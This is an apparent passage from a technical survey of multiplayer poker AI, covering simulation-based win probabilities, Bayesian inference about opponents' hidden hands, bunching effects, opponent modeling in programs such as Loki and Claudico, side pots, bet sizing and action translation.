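The formula does not depend on the number of possible deals. An extra opponent multiplies the work of a complete count by hundreds, but adds only two cards to deal and one hand to compare in each simulated game. MathWorks' *Texas Holdem Win Probabilities*, a downloadable function, can simulate 10,000 six-player games in under a second on a 1.7 GHz dual-core processor. *Apu Kapadia's Too-Good-To-Be-True Nofoldem Holdem Tables for Pre-Flop Odds* (Kapadia, 2005) used four billion simulated games to cover tables of two to ten players.

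Michon dismissed simulations of a few million hands as suitable only for low-precision estimates. They are too imprecise for checking exact counts, as Michon was doing, but precise enough for a player, since three million games bring the standard error down to about 0.03 percentage points. Closer decisions need more games. Loki's call with the ace-queen had a margin of half a point. At a probability of 10.8%, 10,000 games leave a standard error of 0.3 points, which is too large to settle the decision, but 250,000 games reduce it to 0.06.

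The program also has to deal the opponents' hands correctly when their ranges overlap. Suppose Opponent 1 has either the two red aces or the two red kings, Opponent 2 has either the two red aces or the two red queens, and each opponent's actions fit their two possible hands equally well. They cannot both have the aces, so three combinations remain, each with a probability of one third. A program that deals to Opponent 1 first, and then gives Opponent 2 a hand that is still possible, will give Opponent 1 the aces half the time instead of a third of the time. Dealing to Opponent 2 first gives Opponent 2 the aces too often in the same way. The program can avoid this error by drawing both hands independently and throwing away every deal in which they share a card.

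Simulating more games cannot correct a wrong range. Falletta and Woodcock took their seven-five from the last poker hand of the 2006 film *Casino Royale*, in which James Bond holds it against three opponents. It would win 22.33% of the time against random hands, but only 12.30% against the cards the opponents hold in the film (king-queen of one suit, a pair of eights, and ace-six). Bond could not see those cards, but he should have suspected that they were better than random because all three opponents had chosen to stay in.

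### The product rule in a 2025 study

The product rule is still used, even though simulation takes little compute. In *Beyond Game Theory Optimal*, Yi and Yi (2025) measured how closely several self-taught programs matched a reference strategy for no-limit hold'em. Their study included multiway pots, in which three or more players are still competing. They describe estimating the chance of winning such pots by simulation against all the opponents' ranges together. But their reference strategy for three to six players calculates this chance as $e^{k-1}$, where $e$ is the chance of beating one opponent and $k$ is the number of players. One limitation Yi and Yi list is the assumption that opponents' hands are independent.

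With six players, this formula turns a 50% chance against one opponent into 3.1%, although the average hand at such a table wins about one time in six. The two-player version of the reference strategy never raises unless the chance of winning exceeds 55%. For the fifth power to exceed that figure, a hand would have to beat one opponent more than 88.7% of the time, which even a pair of aces doesn't do before the flop. Yi and Yi changed the thresholds for larger tables, but no threshold can correct the order in which the formula ranks hands. Against five opponents, it would still rank a pair of fives above a suited jack-ten.

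The best score for choosing the reference strategy's preferred action was 47.8% with three players and 24.8% with six. That strategy misjudges multiway pots, so a program that estimated its chances correctly could have lost marks for doing so.

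## Inferring hidden hands from several players' actions

The winning probabilities in the last section depend on the opponents' ranges, which a program has to infer from their actions. With one opponent, it needs Bayes' rule and an estimate of how often that opponent takes each action with each hand. With several, it has to apply the rule to all the hidden hands together, because they come from one deck.

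### One belief about all the hands

Let $h_i$ be a possible hand for opponent $i$, and let $w_i(h_i)$ be the probability that this opponent would have acted as observed while holding it. For an opponent who has acted several times, this weight is the product of the probabilities of each action. If no two hands share a card, and none includes a card already in view, the probability of a complete set of hands is

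$$P(h_1, \dots, h_n \mid \text{actions}) \propto w_1(h_1) \times w_2(h_2) \times \dots \times w_n(h_n)$$

Otherwise it is zero. The formula needs no other terms because every possible deal is equally likely before anyone acts. The weights multiply because each player acts only on their own cards and what everyone can see. The exact calculation for Loki in *Multi-Player Considerations* multiplies weights the same way.

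A program that knows everybody's strategy therefore needs only one list of weights per player, as in the belief tables that Pluribus keeps. In hold'em each list has at most 1,326 entries. But a single player's weights are not yet that player's range. The range of opponent 1 is

$$P(h_1 \mid \text{actions}) \propto w_1(h_1) \sum_{h_2, \dots, h_n} w_2(h_2) \times \dots \times w_n(h_n)$$

where the sum covers every set of hands for the other opponents that shares no card with $h_1$ or within itself. An exact sum is as expensive as the complete counts in the last section.

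A game with four cards shows why the sum matters. The deck has an ace, a king, a queen and a jack, ranked from high to low. Three players each put in one chip and receive one card, and the fourth card stays face down. Each player in turn folds or bets three chips. Player 3 acts last and holds the king, which leaves six possible deals. Player 1 always bets with the ace and always folds a queen or a jack. Player 2 always bets with the ace and bluffs one time in three with a queen or a jack.

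| Player 1's card | Player 2's card | Weight after Player 1 folds | Weight after Player 2 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace | Queen | 0 | 0 |
| Ace | Jack | 0 | 0 |
| Queen | Ace | 1 | 1 |
| Queen | Jack | 1 | 1/3 |
| Jack | Ace | 1 | 1 |
| Jack | Queen | 1 | 1/3 |

At the start, Player 2 has the ace in two of the six deals, a probability of 1/3. Player 1's fold rules out two deals, and Player 2 has the ace in two of the remaining four, so the probability rises to 1/2. A program that keeps a separate belief about each opponent would leave it at 1/3, because Player 2 has not acted yet.

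The error remains after Player 2 bets. The correct probability of the ace is now 3/4, but the program with separate beliefs calculates 3/5. Player 3 must pay three chips to win a pot of six, so calling requires a winning probability of at least one third. The king beats only a bluff, so it wins 25% of the time. The program calculates 40% and therefore calls. It estimates an average gain of 0.6 chips, but the call loses 0.75 on average.

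### Why folded hands still matter

Papp (1998) explains in *Weight Array* that the poker program Loki converted each opponent's list of weights into probabilities without using the other opponents' lists. When one opponent seemed likely to have an ace, Loki did not lower the chance that the others had one. When a player folded, it discarded that player's list. Papp accepted these errors to save computation.

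People mostly fold weak cards, so after several players fold, those who have yet to act are more likely than usual to hold strong ones. Poker players call this effect "bunching". Poker1's *MCU poker tip* gives the example of a ten-player table where the first seven players fold. The next player should raise with fewer hands than if the deal had begun with only three players, because the two blinds are more likely to have aces.

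Suppose six players fold at a nine-player table and the next player has no ace. If none of the six would ever fold an ace, all four aces are among the 38 other unseen cards. The chance that at least one of the two blinds has an ace is then 37%, compared with 29% if the folds are ignored. Real players fold some weak aces, so 37% is an upper limit and the true figure lies between the two.

In *An Evaluation of Bunching*, written for Card Player, Daniel Kimberg measured how six players folding at such a table changes the next player's winning chances. His simulation dealt random hands, used a published chart of starting hands to decide who would fold, and kept only the deals in which all six players folded. It then compared the next player's average share of the pot against the two blinds with the share against two random hands. Ace-king and ace-queen gained about three percentage points, probably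 because the blinds more often held high cards that these hands beat. Big pairs and hands such as king-queen lost two to three points, and most other hands lost one or two. Kimberg also ran a version in which the players never folded an ace.

Each figure came from 10,000 deals, with every possible set of community cards counted for each deal. That is enough to establish the larger differences, but a change of one percentage point could be partly luck. Kimberg concluded that bunching would rarely decide how to play a hand before the flop. It can matter more when the stakes are high. If three players go all-in with 100 big blinds each, three percentage points of the pot are worth nine big blinds.

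Solvers, which compute near-equilibrium strategies for particular situations, long did not account for the effect. The developer b-inary added an option to *desktop-postflop*, a free solver for play after the flop, that takes the ranges of up to four folded players, and believed it to be the first of its kind. The solver counts the card combinations exactly, according to *postflop solver*, b-inary's documentation for the underlying code. Pretending that the deck contains extra high cards would take less computation. Exact counting makes the solver much slower because, each time it compares two hands at the end of the betting, it has to account for the combinations of cards the folded players could have held given those two hands.

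### Reading actions without knowing the strategy

All these calculations assume the players' strategies are known. In a real game, a program also has to estimate them from the play of opponents who respond to one another and seldom show their cards.

*Opponent Modeling in Poker* (Billings, Papp and colleagues, 1998) describes how the program Loki inferred opponents' hidden hands from how often they took each action. Loki sorted each opponent's actions into 36 categories, according to the action, its cost and the round of betting. If an opponent played 30% of hands before the flop, Loki treated these as roughly the best 30%. It gave full weight to hands well above the cutoff, a weight of 0.01 to hands well below it, and intermediate weights to those in between. No weight started at zero, because an opponent might do something unexpected.

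After the flop, Loki multiplied each weight by a factor that depended on the hand's effective strength, $EHS$, the measure that combines the chance of being ahead with the chance of catching up. If the opponent's past frequencies suggested a typical cutoff of $\mu$ with a margin of $\sigma$ on either side, the factor was

$$\frac{EHS - \mu + \sigma}{2\sigma}$$

with a minimum of 0.01 and a maximum of 1. Billings and colleagues work through a case in which the flop is the three of hearts, the four of clubs and the jack of hearts. An opponent who called before the flop now bets, with $\mu = 0.6$ and $\sigma = 0.2$.

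| Opponent's possible hand | Weight before the bet | Effective strength | Factor | Weight after the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ace and jack of clubs | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ace of clubs, queen of diamonds | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Five and two of hearts | 0.20 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Jack of clubs, four of hearts | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Queen and ten of spades | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

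The jack-four is the strongest hand in the table, but it remains unlikely because this opponent would probably have folded it before the flop. The queen-ten was worth playing then, but the opponent would have little reason to bet with it now.

The 36 categories leave out the other players' actions. Loki accounted for these through the effective strength, as Papp (1998) explains in *Modeling Abstraction*. If the first opponent checked and the second bet, Loki lowered the first opponent's weights for strong hands, then used the new weights to judge how strong each possible hand would have looked to the second. A middling hand looks better after someone else has shown weakness, so the bet is weaker evidence against it. For the same reason, Loki kept a list of weights for itself, representing what the others could infer about its hand. When modeling its opponents' decisions, Loki left its own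 cards in the deck because the opponents did not know it held them.

Loki learned from every action, including those of players who never showed their cards. This avoids the bias in BPP's tables, which came only from showdowns, but it works only if players bet more often with better hands. If an opponent bet the best 15% of hands and bluffed with the worst 15%, Loki would record bets 30% of the time and infer that the opponent bets the best 30% of hands. It would miss every bluff and include hands ranked between the top 15% and the top 30%, which this opponent never bets.

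Billings and colleagues tested the method at simulated ten-player tables. They dealt the same cards ten times with the seats rearranged, so every program played every hand. Two copies each of five versions of the program Loki played 100,000 deals. The two versions that updated weights after each action beat the three that did not, and the one with a separate model for each opponent did best. In another test, one copy with separate models played against nine basic copies and won about \$5,000 over 100,000 deals with a \$2 big blind, or 25 mbb/game.

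Most of the opponents were programs closely related to the one modeling them, which made them unusually easy to predict. Against people on the internet, Loki won both with and without the new models, but luck made the results too noisy to tell which version was better. Billings and colleagues also point out that a good player can exploit the method by playing cautiously for a while and then bluffing opponents who now expect caution.

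The version without separate models assumed that everyone played roughly as Loki did. Sturtevant, Zinkevich and Bowling (2006), in *Prob-Maxn*, report that such an assumption can hurt a program's play even when nothing is hidden. They used three-player Spades, in which players predict how many tricks, or rounds of card play, they will win. Everyone could see all the cards, and the programs searched every line of play to the end. One type of program tried to avoid winning too many extra tricks, which eventually bring a penalty, while the other took as many as possible. When each type knew the other's aim, the first won nearly 75% of games. When each assumed that the others shared its own aim, the first won 44%.

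### Learning strategies when most hands stay hidden

Loki kept one estimate of each opponent's strategy, whereas Southey and colleagues drew 1,000 possible strategies at random before each match and updated the probability of each one during play. They assumed that the opponent's strategy never changed, which they admitted was unrealistic.

In full hold'em, a player almost never meets the same information set twice, so learning about each one separately is impractical. One approach was to describe the opponent's whole strategy with ten numbers supplied by an expert. Five covered such things as how strong a hand the opponent needed to raise and how often the opponent bluffed. The other five described how the opponent thought the program played.

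Their model covers one opponent. With two opponents, evidence about one player's strategy depends on the program's estimate of the other's strategy. In the four-card game, suppose Player 3 does not know whether Player 2 bets only with the ace or also bluffs one time in three. Player 1 folds and Player 2 bets.

If Player 1 folds only queens and jacks, Player 2 has the ace half the time. The probability of a bet is then 1/2 without bluffing and 2/3 with it, so a bet favors the bluffing strategy by 4 to 3. If Player 1 folds every card, including the ace, the fold reveals nothing, and Player 2 has the ace only a third of the time. The probability of a bet is then 1/3 without bluffing and 5/9 with it, so a bet favors the bluffing strategy by 5 to 3. Player 3 therefore has to judge Player 1's and Player 2's strategies together, as with their cards.

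Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, built a program that does this for three-player Kuhn poker. The game uses the same four cards, with a one-chip ante and a single one-chip bet. A player's strategy may depend on the order of play, so the program models both opponents in each of three positions. For each of these six cases, it draws ten possible strategies from around a Nash equilibrium. After every deal, it updates the probabilities of all 100 combinations of the two opponents' strategies, then averages the strategies for each opponent. The program plays an equilibrium strategy for the first 100 deals, then switches to the best response to those averages.

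The researchers tested the modeling program against three exact equilibrium strategies and ten programs written by students, some of which may have changed their play during a match. Each group of three programs played ten matches of 3,000 deals in every seating order, with the same cards dealt to each position. The modeling program won the most, averaging 48 thousandths of a chip per deal. The equilibrium strategies averaged 37, 35 and 30, and the best student program averaged 34. The standard errors are at most 0.6, so luck does not explain the lead. The modeling program used the equilibrium strategy that averaged 37 for its first 100 deals, so modeling added about 11 thousandths per deal. Some opponents were very weak, including one that lost 172 thousandths per deal, and the averages do not measure how much modeling would gain against strong opponents alone.

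The starting assumptions mattered more than anything the program learned. When the ten strategies came from a distribution centered on random play instead of an equilibrium, the program lost 54 per deal and finished 13th of 14. In *Bayes-Relational Learning of Opponent Models from Incomplete Information in No-Limit Poker*, Ponsen, Ramon and colleagues learned general expectations about how people play, used these as the starting point, and then adapted them to each opponent.

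Drawing more strategies also improved the results, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten strategies for each of five opponents give 100,000 combinations. Southey and colleagues used 1,000 strategies for a single opponent, and using that many for each of five would give $10^{15}$ combinations.

Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, later proved that a small set of candidate strategies can mislead a program however long it plays. Suppose an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, and the program considers three candidates:

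| Candidate | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The average of the three is exactly the opponent's strategy, so the program could represent the truth by giving each candidate equal probability. But Bayes' rule favors the candidate that best explains the evidence, which is the first. After 300 rounds with equal numbers of each choice, the next most probable candidate has less than 0.2% of the probability. The program will then always play scissors because it wrongly predicts a profit, and the opponent can exploit this by switching to rock. Southey and colleagues saw the same kind of concentration in Leduc hold'em, where a single candidate dominated within 20 deals.

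Ganzfried's alternative searches all possible strategies for the one that best fits the starting assumptions and the observations. With one opponent, the search can't get stuck on a strategy that is only locally best, so it reliably finds the best fit. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) states, for a method called FMAP, two kinds of condition under which the fit approaches the opponent's true strategy: no other strategy can produce the same observations, and play keeps returning to every information set at which the opponent acts.

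When a deal ends in a fold, the cards usually stay hidden, so a player may be unable to learn how an opponent bets with each hand. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) describes a small game in which the opponent has a king or a jack with equal probability and makes a big or a small bet against a player who always has a queen. An opponent who bets big with every king and small with every jack bets big half the time, and so does one who does the reverse. A player who never sees the opponent's cards cannot tell the two apart, but should fold to a big bet from the first and call one from the second. *Game Arena* (2026), a two-player contest between language models, avoids this problem by revealing both players' cards after every deal, including those that end in a fold.

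Recent work has mostly studied play against one opponent. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a heads-up program that looks for patterns in an opponent's play across many deals. Ganzfried describes facing several opponents, whose strategies may be correlated, as a further difficulty. His search also depends on having only one unknown strategy. With two, the probability of an observation includes products of the two opponents' unknown action probabilities. The function being searched can then have several peaks, so the search may find the best fit near its starting point but miss the best fit overall.

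## Betting up to the whole stack

A player who knew every opponent's range could calculate the chance of winning at a showdown, but would still have to decide how much money to risk. When players can bet everything in front of them, a single bet can multiply the cost of reaching the showdown.

### When the price of staying in can change

Korb and colleagues started from the calling threshold $k/(c+nk)$, where $c$ is the pot, $n$ is the number of players and $k$ is the amount each will still pay before the showdown. With 10 chips in the pot and one opponent, the threshold is 14% if each player will pay 2 more chips and 48% if each will pay 100 more. In no-limit poker, the opponent helps choose $k$ and can do so after the player has called once.

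For example, a player with a 30% chance of winning might call a bet of 2 into the pot of 10. If nobody bets again, the call gains 2.2 chips on average. But suppose the opponent then bets 98 into the pot of 14, whatever their cards. Calling that bet would require a 47% chance of winning, so the player folds and loses the 2 chips every time. This bet is risky for the opponent, because the player will sometimes have a hand strong enough to call. The value of the first call therefore depends on how both players will act later, which a single figure for $k$ leaves out.

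A bet can also win the pot without a showdown. If the pot is $P$, the bet is $s$, the opponent folds with probability $f$, and the bettor wins a fraction $w$ of the showdowns that follow a call, the bet is worth on average

$$fP + (1-f)\bigl[w(P+s) - (1-w)s\bigr]$$

With a worthless hand, $w$ is zero. A bluff of 10 into a pot of 10 then breaks even if the opponent folds half the time, and a bluff of 100 into the same pot breaks even if the opponent folds 91% of the time.

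The $w$ in this formula is usually lower than the winning probability before the bet, because opponents fold their weak hands and call with their strong ones. Spears (2026), in *Limit Continuous Poker*, analyzes a simple game that shows how much lower it can be. Two players share a pot of 1, and each receives a random number between 0 and 1. The bettor can check, in which case the higher number wins, or bet any amount $s$. The caller then calls or folds. In equilibrium with no limit on the bet, the caller needs a number above

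$$1 - \frac{6}{7(1+s)}$$

The table applies this formula to a bettor whose number is 0.8, which would beat 80% of random numbers.

| Bet, as a multiple of the pot | Share of hands that call | Bettor's chance of winning after a call |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 65% |
| 1 | 43% | 53% |
| 2 | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 21% | 7% |

In hold'em this effect builds over four betting rounds. A pot becomes large only if at least two players keep putting money in, and they usually do so with better hands than the ones they fold. A hand that is ahead of most random hands may therefore win many small pots and lose the few large ones. A program that estimates its chance of winning against random hands, or against the range of hands an opponent had before the last bet, will be most overconfident when the most money is at stake.

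### Unequal stacks and side pots

The threshold formula assumes that everybody puts in the same amount and competes for the same pot. Both assumptions may fail when several players have unequal stacks. Suppose three players go all-in with 20, 50 and 100 chips. The player with 20 can win only 20 from each opponent, so the main pot is 60. The other two each put another 30 into a side pot, which also comes to 60. The remaining 50 chips go back to the player with 100, because nobody can match them.

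Suppose the three players have the best hand 40%, 35% and 25% of the time, in order of stack size, and the player with 50 beats the player with 100 in 55% of deals.

| Stack | From the main pot | From the side pot | Returned | Expected total | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | – | – | 24 | +4 |
| 50 | 21 | 33 | – | 54 | +4 |
| 100 | 15 | 27 | 50 | 92 | −8 |

The chances of having the best hand are not enough to fill in this table, because when the player with 20 chips wins the main pot, the side pot goes to whoever has the second-best hand. The figure of 55% means that the player with 50 comes second in half of those deals. That player's expected total would be 66 if they always came second in those deals and 42 if they never did. A simulation therefore has to record the order of all the hands, not only the winner. Six players with different stacks could create five pots,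 each with a different set of contestants.

Treating several pots as one can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose each of three players has put in 20 chips, which leaves the shortest stack all-in, and the player with the largest stack bets the rest. The third player, who started with 50 chips, must put in the remaining 30 to call. This player has the best of the three hands 20% of the time and beats the bettor 45% of the time. A program that treated the two pots as a single pot of 120 would expect to get back 24 chips and would fold. The player can actually expect 12 chips from the main pot of 60 and 27 from the side pot of 60, so calling gains 9 chips on average.

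Side pots also make bluffing less profitable, because a player who is all-in cannot fold. In a two-player pot, a bluff that makes the opponent fold wins everything. If a third player is all-in, a bluffer with the worst possible hand can make the only opponent with chips left fold, but still loses the main pot to the all-in player and wins only the money already in the side pot, if there is any.

### Bet size as a choice and a signal

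In no-limit poker, a bet's size is evidence about the bettor's cards. A player who bet more with better hands and never bluffed would give them away. In the equilibrium Spears describes, the bettor does bet more with better hands, but mixes in bluffs of every size. The bettor checks with numbers between 1/7 and 4/7, bluffs with lower numbers and bets for value with higher ones, hoping that a worse hand will call. Exactly two numbers lead to a bet of size $s$:

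$$\text{strong: } 1-\frac{3}{7(1+s)^2} \qquad\qquad \text{weak: } \frac{3s+1}{7(1+s)^3}$$

A bet the size of the pot, for example, comes from 0.893 or 0.071. The caller can work out both numbers but cannot tell which one the bettor has. They are not equally likely, because the band of weak numbers that lead to bets of about this size is only half as wide as the band of strong ones. A third of such bets are therefore bluffs, and the caller, who pays 1 to win 2, needs to win exactly a third of the time. For a bet of any size, the share of bluffs is

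$$\frac{s}{1+2s}$$

This is the threshold $k/(c+nk)$ again, with a pot of 1, two players and $k=s$. The share of bets that are bluffs rises from 8% when the bet is a tenth of the pot to 48% when it is ten times the pot.

The weakest hands make the biggest bluffs in this equilibrium. Spears chose that order partly because it matches poker players' advice. Bluffs of every size earn the same against a caller who plays the equilibrium.

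Table stakes limit how large $s$ can be, and Spears also solves the game with such a cap. Without a cap, the bettor gains 1/14 of the pot on average. Allowing only pot-sized bets reduces this to 1/18. If the bettor can choose any size up to the pot, the gain is 89% of the unlimited figure. With a cap of twice the pot it is 97%, so very large bets add little to the bettor's average gain in this game.

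They matter much more for individual hands. By Spears's formulas, the best possible hand gains 0.44 pots from betting when the cap is one pot, and up to 0.86 when there is no cap. A hand of 0.8 gains slightly less without the cap, 0.086 pots instead of 0.091, even though its best bet was already below the cap. With no cap, the bettor bluffs more often and the caller becomes more cautious about bets of every size, so the hand of 0.8 gets fewer calls from worse hands.

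Large bets most benefit a player who knows more than the opponent. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes the Clairvoyance Game, which Ankenman and Chen solved. One player has a winning or a losing hand with equal probability and knows which. The other player knows only the odds. The informed player can bet any amount up to a stack of $S$ into a pot of 1. In equilibrium, this player always goes all-in with a winning hand and sometimes with a losing one, even if the stack is a million times the pot.

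To make bluffing break even, the uninformed player must call with probability $1/(1+S)$. The informed player then wins, on average,

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{S}{1+S}\right)$$

Without betting, each player would get half the pot. With a stack equal to the pot, the informed player gets 75%, and with a stack 100 times the pot, 99.5%. The cards and the hidden information are the same in both cases, but the larger stack lets the informed player put more pressure on the opponent.

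Hold'em players rarely have such certainty, and very large bets also require precision about the cards. Claudico, a heads-up program that Ganzfried helped to build, once bluffed about 19,000 chips into a pot of 1,700 with three spades on the table and none in its hand. Holding one spade would have reduced the opponent's possible flushes from 45 to 36. That difference matters more for huge bets, because opponents call them with only a few very strong hands. On the river, Claudico grouped hands by their chance of winning, so it didn't distinguish worthless hands with a spade from those without one. Its developers removed the largest bets partway through the match. One of its human opponents later said that, by the players' own analysis, those bets had been making money for Claudico.

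### How large the game becomes

Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, published the first exact counts of game states for the heads-up games in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. A game state is everything that has happened in a deal so far, as seen by an observer who knows all the players' cards.

| Game | Stack in big blinds | Game states | Information sets |
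|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Never limits a bet | $3.16 \times 10^{17}$ | $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ |
| No-limit, \$1–\$2 blinds, \$400 stacks | 200 | $1.38 \times 10^{51}$ | $1.39 \times 10^{48}$ |
| No-limit, \$1–\$2 blinds, \$1,000 stacks | 500 | $7.16 \times 10^{75}$ | $7.23 \times 10^{72}$ |
| No-limit, \$50–\$100 blinds, \$20,000 stacks | 200 | $6.31 \times 10^{164}$ | $6.38 \times 10^{161}$ |

Every row has about 990 times as many states as information sets. This is the expected ratio, because nearly all the states are on the river, where an opponent could hold any of 990 pairs of cards.

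The size of the limit game is easy to calculate because the possible bets in one round do not depend on earlier rounds. Johanson multiplies the number of ways to deal the cards by the number of betting sequences in each round, then adds up the rounds. In no-limit poker the possible bets do depend on earlier rounds, because earlier bets determine how much each player has left. Listing every sequence would be impossible, but many sequences lead to the same situation, and the legal bets depend only on the player's remaining stack, the bet to be matched and whether the player may check. Johanson's program counts how many sequences lead to each combination of these three, one round at a time. For the largest game it used about 400 million counters and took nearly two days.

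A strategy for a game of this size is too large to store. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a self-play algorithm that shifts probability towards actions that would have done better in earlier play, normally keeps two numbers for every action at every information set. Johanson calculates that storing these numbers would take 523 terabytes for limit hold'em, after merging hands that differ only in their suits. The largest no-limit game would need about $10^{138}$ yottabytes (one yottabyte is roughly a trillion terabytes).

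These numbers make no-limit poker look harder than it is. The two games with 200-big-blind stacks differ only in how finely players can divide their chips, yet the \$20,000 game has more than $10^{113}$ times as many states as the \$400 game. Someone who played the \$400 game well would need to learn almost nothing new to play the \$20,000 game. Johanson remarks that a program with a \$20,000 stack would gain little from distinguishing a \$99 bet from a \$101 bet.

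### Choosing a few bet sizes

Programs take advantage of this by solving a smaller game in which only a few bets are legal, a technique called action abstraction. In *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009) used a common early version that allowed players only to fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in.

Later programs varied the choices with the situation. *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* (2021) lists the bet sizes Libratus considered on the river. For the first bet, they were a quarter, a half, one, two, four and eight times the pot, as well as all-in. After repeated raises, only 0.7 times the pot and all-in remained. Libratus's calculations included fewer sizes for its opponent than for itself. *Student of Games* (2021) describes a program for several games that reduced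 up to 20,000 possible poker actions to three: fold, check/call, or bet. At the start of each deal, it chose a random bet size between half the pot and the whole pot. Pluribus, the six-player program, considers between one and 14 sizes.

With short stacks, players need few choices. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) cites a common rule that players with fewer than about eight big blinds should only go all-in or fold. An action is dominated if another choice does at least as well whatever the opponents do, so a program can drop it without loss. The paper checks each hand separately for such actions, using online games with stacks of eight or ten big blinds. *Computing an Approximate Jam/Fold Equilibrium for 3-player No-Limit Texas Hold'em Tournaments* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2008) uses the same simplification to compute strategies for three players. Earlier work had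 shown that playing this way was nearly optimal for two players.

Deeper stacks have no such simple rule. Brown and Sandholm (2015), in *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games*, pointed out that it is hard to know which bet sizes matter without solving the game, and the game is too large to solve without first choosing sizes. They proposed doing both at once. Kroer and Sandholm (2015), in *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games*, proved limits on how much a player can lose by replacing a continuous range of actions with a few points.

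Adding bet sizes does not always help. Schnizlein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a strategy computed in a more detailed version of a game can lose more to a perfect opponent than one computed in a coarser version. Each strategy is an equilibrium only in its own smaller game, where the opponent lacks some of the real game's options.

### Interpreting an unexpected bet

A program can restrict its own bets but not those of its human opponents. If it has a strategy only for bets of 100 and 900, it has to decide how to respond to a bet of 300, a step researchers call action translation.

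The simplest method treats the bet as the closest known size. Early programs compared sizes by their ratio, so the boundary between 100 and 900 was $\sqrt{100 \times 900} = 300$. An opponent who knows this can profit on both sides of the boundary.

Suppose the pot is 100 and the opponent is the informed player in the Clairvoyance Game. The program should call a bet of 290 with probability 100/390, or 26%. Instead it treats the bet as 100 and calls half the time. A winning hand then earns the opponent an average of 145 chips beyond the pot instead of 74. If the opponent bets 310, the program treats the bet as 900 and calls only one time in ten. A bluff of that size should break even, but it gains 59 chips on average.

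Schnizlein and colleagues showed how costly this can be in heads-up hold'em with a \$2 big blind and \$1,000 stacks. They wrote an opponent that ignored its own cards. It made the largest bet that the program would treat as pot-sized, then the smallest that the program would treat as all-in. The program therefore greatly underestimated the pot and folded too often. The opponent won \$27 per deal, or about 13,500 mbb/game, 18 times what it would have won from a player who folded every hand. Within 100 deals, the researchers could also work out how such a program rounded bets.

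They instead had the program choose at random between the two nearest sizes, with probabilities that depend on how close each is. The opponent that ignored its cards then lost \$5.66 per deal. In Leduc hold'em, where the researchers could calculate the best possible counter-strategy, random rounding reduced the program's worst-case loss in all 16 comparisons. With a one-chip ante and fold, call, pot and all-in as the only choices, a perfect opponent acting first could still win 0.92 chips per deal from the program, down from 1.44.

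Ganzfried and Sandholm (2013), in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, introduced a better-founded rule, the pseudo-harmonic mapping. Let $A$ and $B$ be the known sizes below and above a bet $x$, all measured as multiples of the pot. The program treats the bet as $A$ with probability

$$f(x) = \frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

and as $B$ otherwise. For a bet of 300 into a pot of 100, $A=1$, $B=9$ and $x=3$, so

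$$f(3) = \frac{6 \times 2}{8 \times 4} = 0.375$$

The Clairvoyance Game shows why the formula has this form. A player should call a bet of $A$ with probability $1/(1+A)$ and a bet of $B$ with probability $1/(1+B)$. The mapping mixes the two responses so that the overall probability of calling is $1/(1+x)$. In the example, the program calls half the time when it reads the bet as 100 and a tenth of the time when it reads it as 900:

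$$0.375 \times 0.5 + 0.625 \times 0.1 = 0.25 = \frac{1}{1+3}$$

This is the correct frequency for the real bet. Choosing in proportion to distance would mean treating the bet as 100 in three quarters of cases and calling 40% of the time, which is far too often.

Ganzfried and Sandholm found that a perfect opponent could exploit their mapping much less than earlier mappings. Against programs from the 2012 competition, their mapping did about as well as the others, which suggests that few of those programs were trying to exploit rounding. They also found that a program could sometimes play better if its smaller game included bad bets and left out optimal ones.

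### When the program has the wrong pot in mind

Even a well-designed mapping leaves the program working with the wrong pot size. Claudico used the pseudo-harmonic mapping in 2015, when it lost to four heads-up specialists by about 92 mbb/game over 80,000 deals, a result significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. Ganzfried describes a hand in which Claudico had an ace and a four of the same suit and folded before the flop, after putting in nearly half its stack. It had treated the opponent's raise as a smaller one, so it was following a strategy for a pot to which it had contributed about 7,000 chips, when it had actually put in almost 10,000. Claudico needed only about a 25% chance of winning for a call to be profitable, and it had about a 33% chance against the opponent's pair of nines.

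In another hand, an opponent raised by slightly less than the smallest raise Claudico had a strategy for. Claudico treated such raises as calls about 3% of the time, and did so here. It later folded a strong hand after putting in about three quarters of its stack. Doug Polk, one of the specialists, agreed that both folds would have been reasonable in the smaller pots Claudico had assumed. Ganzfried calls this the off-tree problem, because the actual bet lies outside the tree of possibilities for which the program has a strategy. Choosing different bet sizes for the tree would only move the gaps between them.

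The most successful solution has been to compute a new strategy during play, starting from the real pot and including the opponent's actual bet. Claudico did this only on the river. Libratus also did it in earlier rounds, which worked better than translating the bets. In Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm kept the pseudo-harmonic mapping for small differences in the first betting round and had the program search for a new strategy in other cases.

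*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) describes leading competition programs of the time as solving a smaller game and translating the real betting into it. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) calls such methods "mostly obsolete", because a program that looked for their weaknesses had beaten even the best of them by huge margins. That judgment holds for programs that rely entirely on a fixed strategy and translation, but programs that search during play still have to choose which bets to consider.

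### Learning the sizes during training

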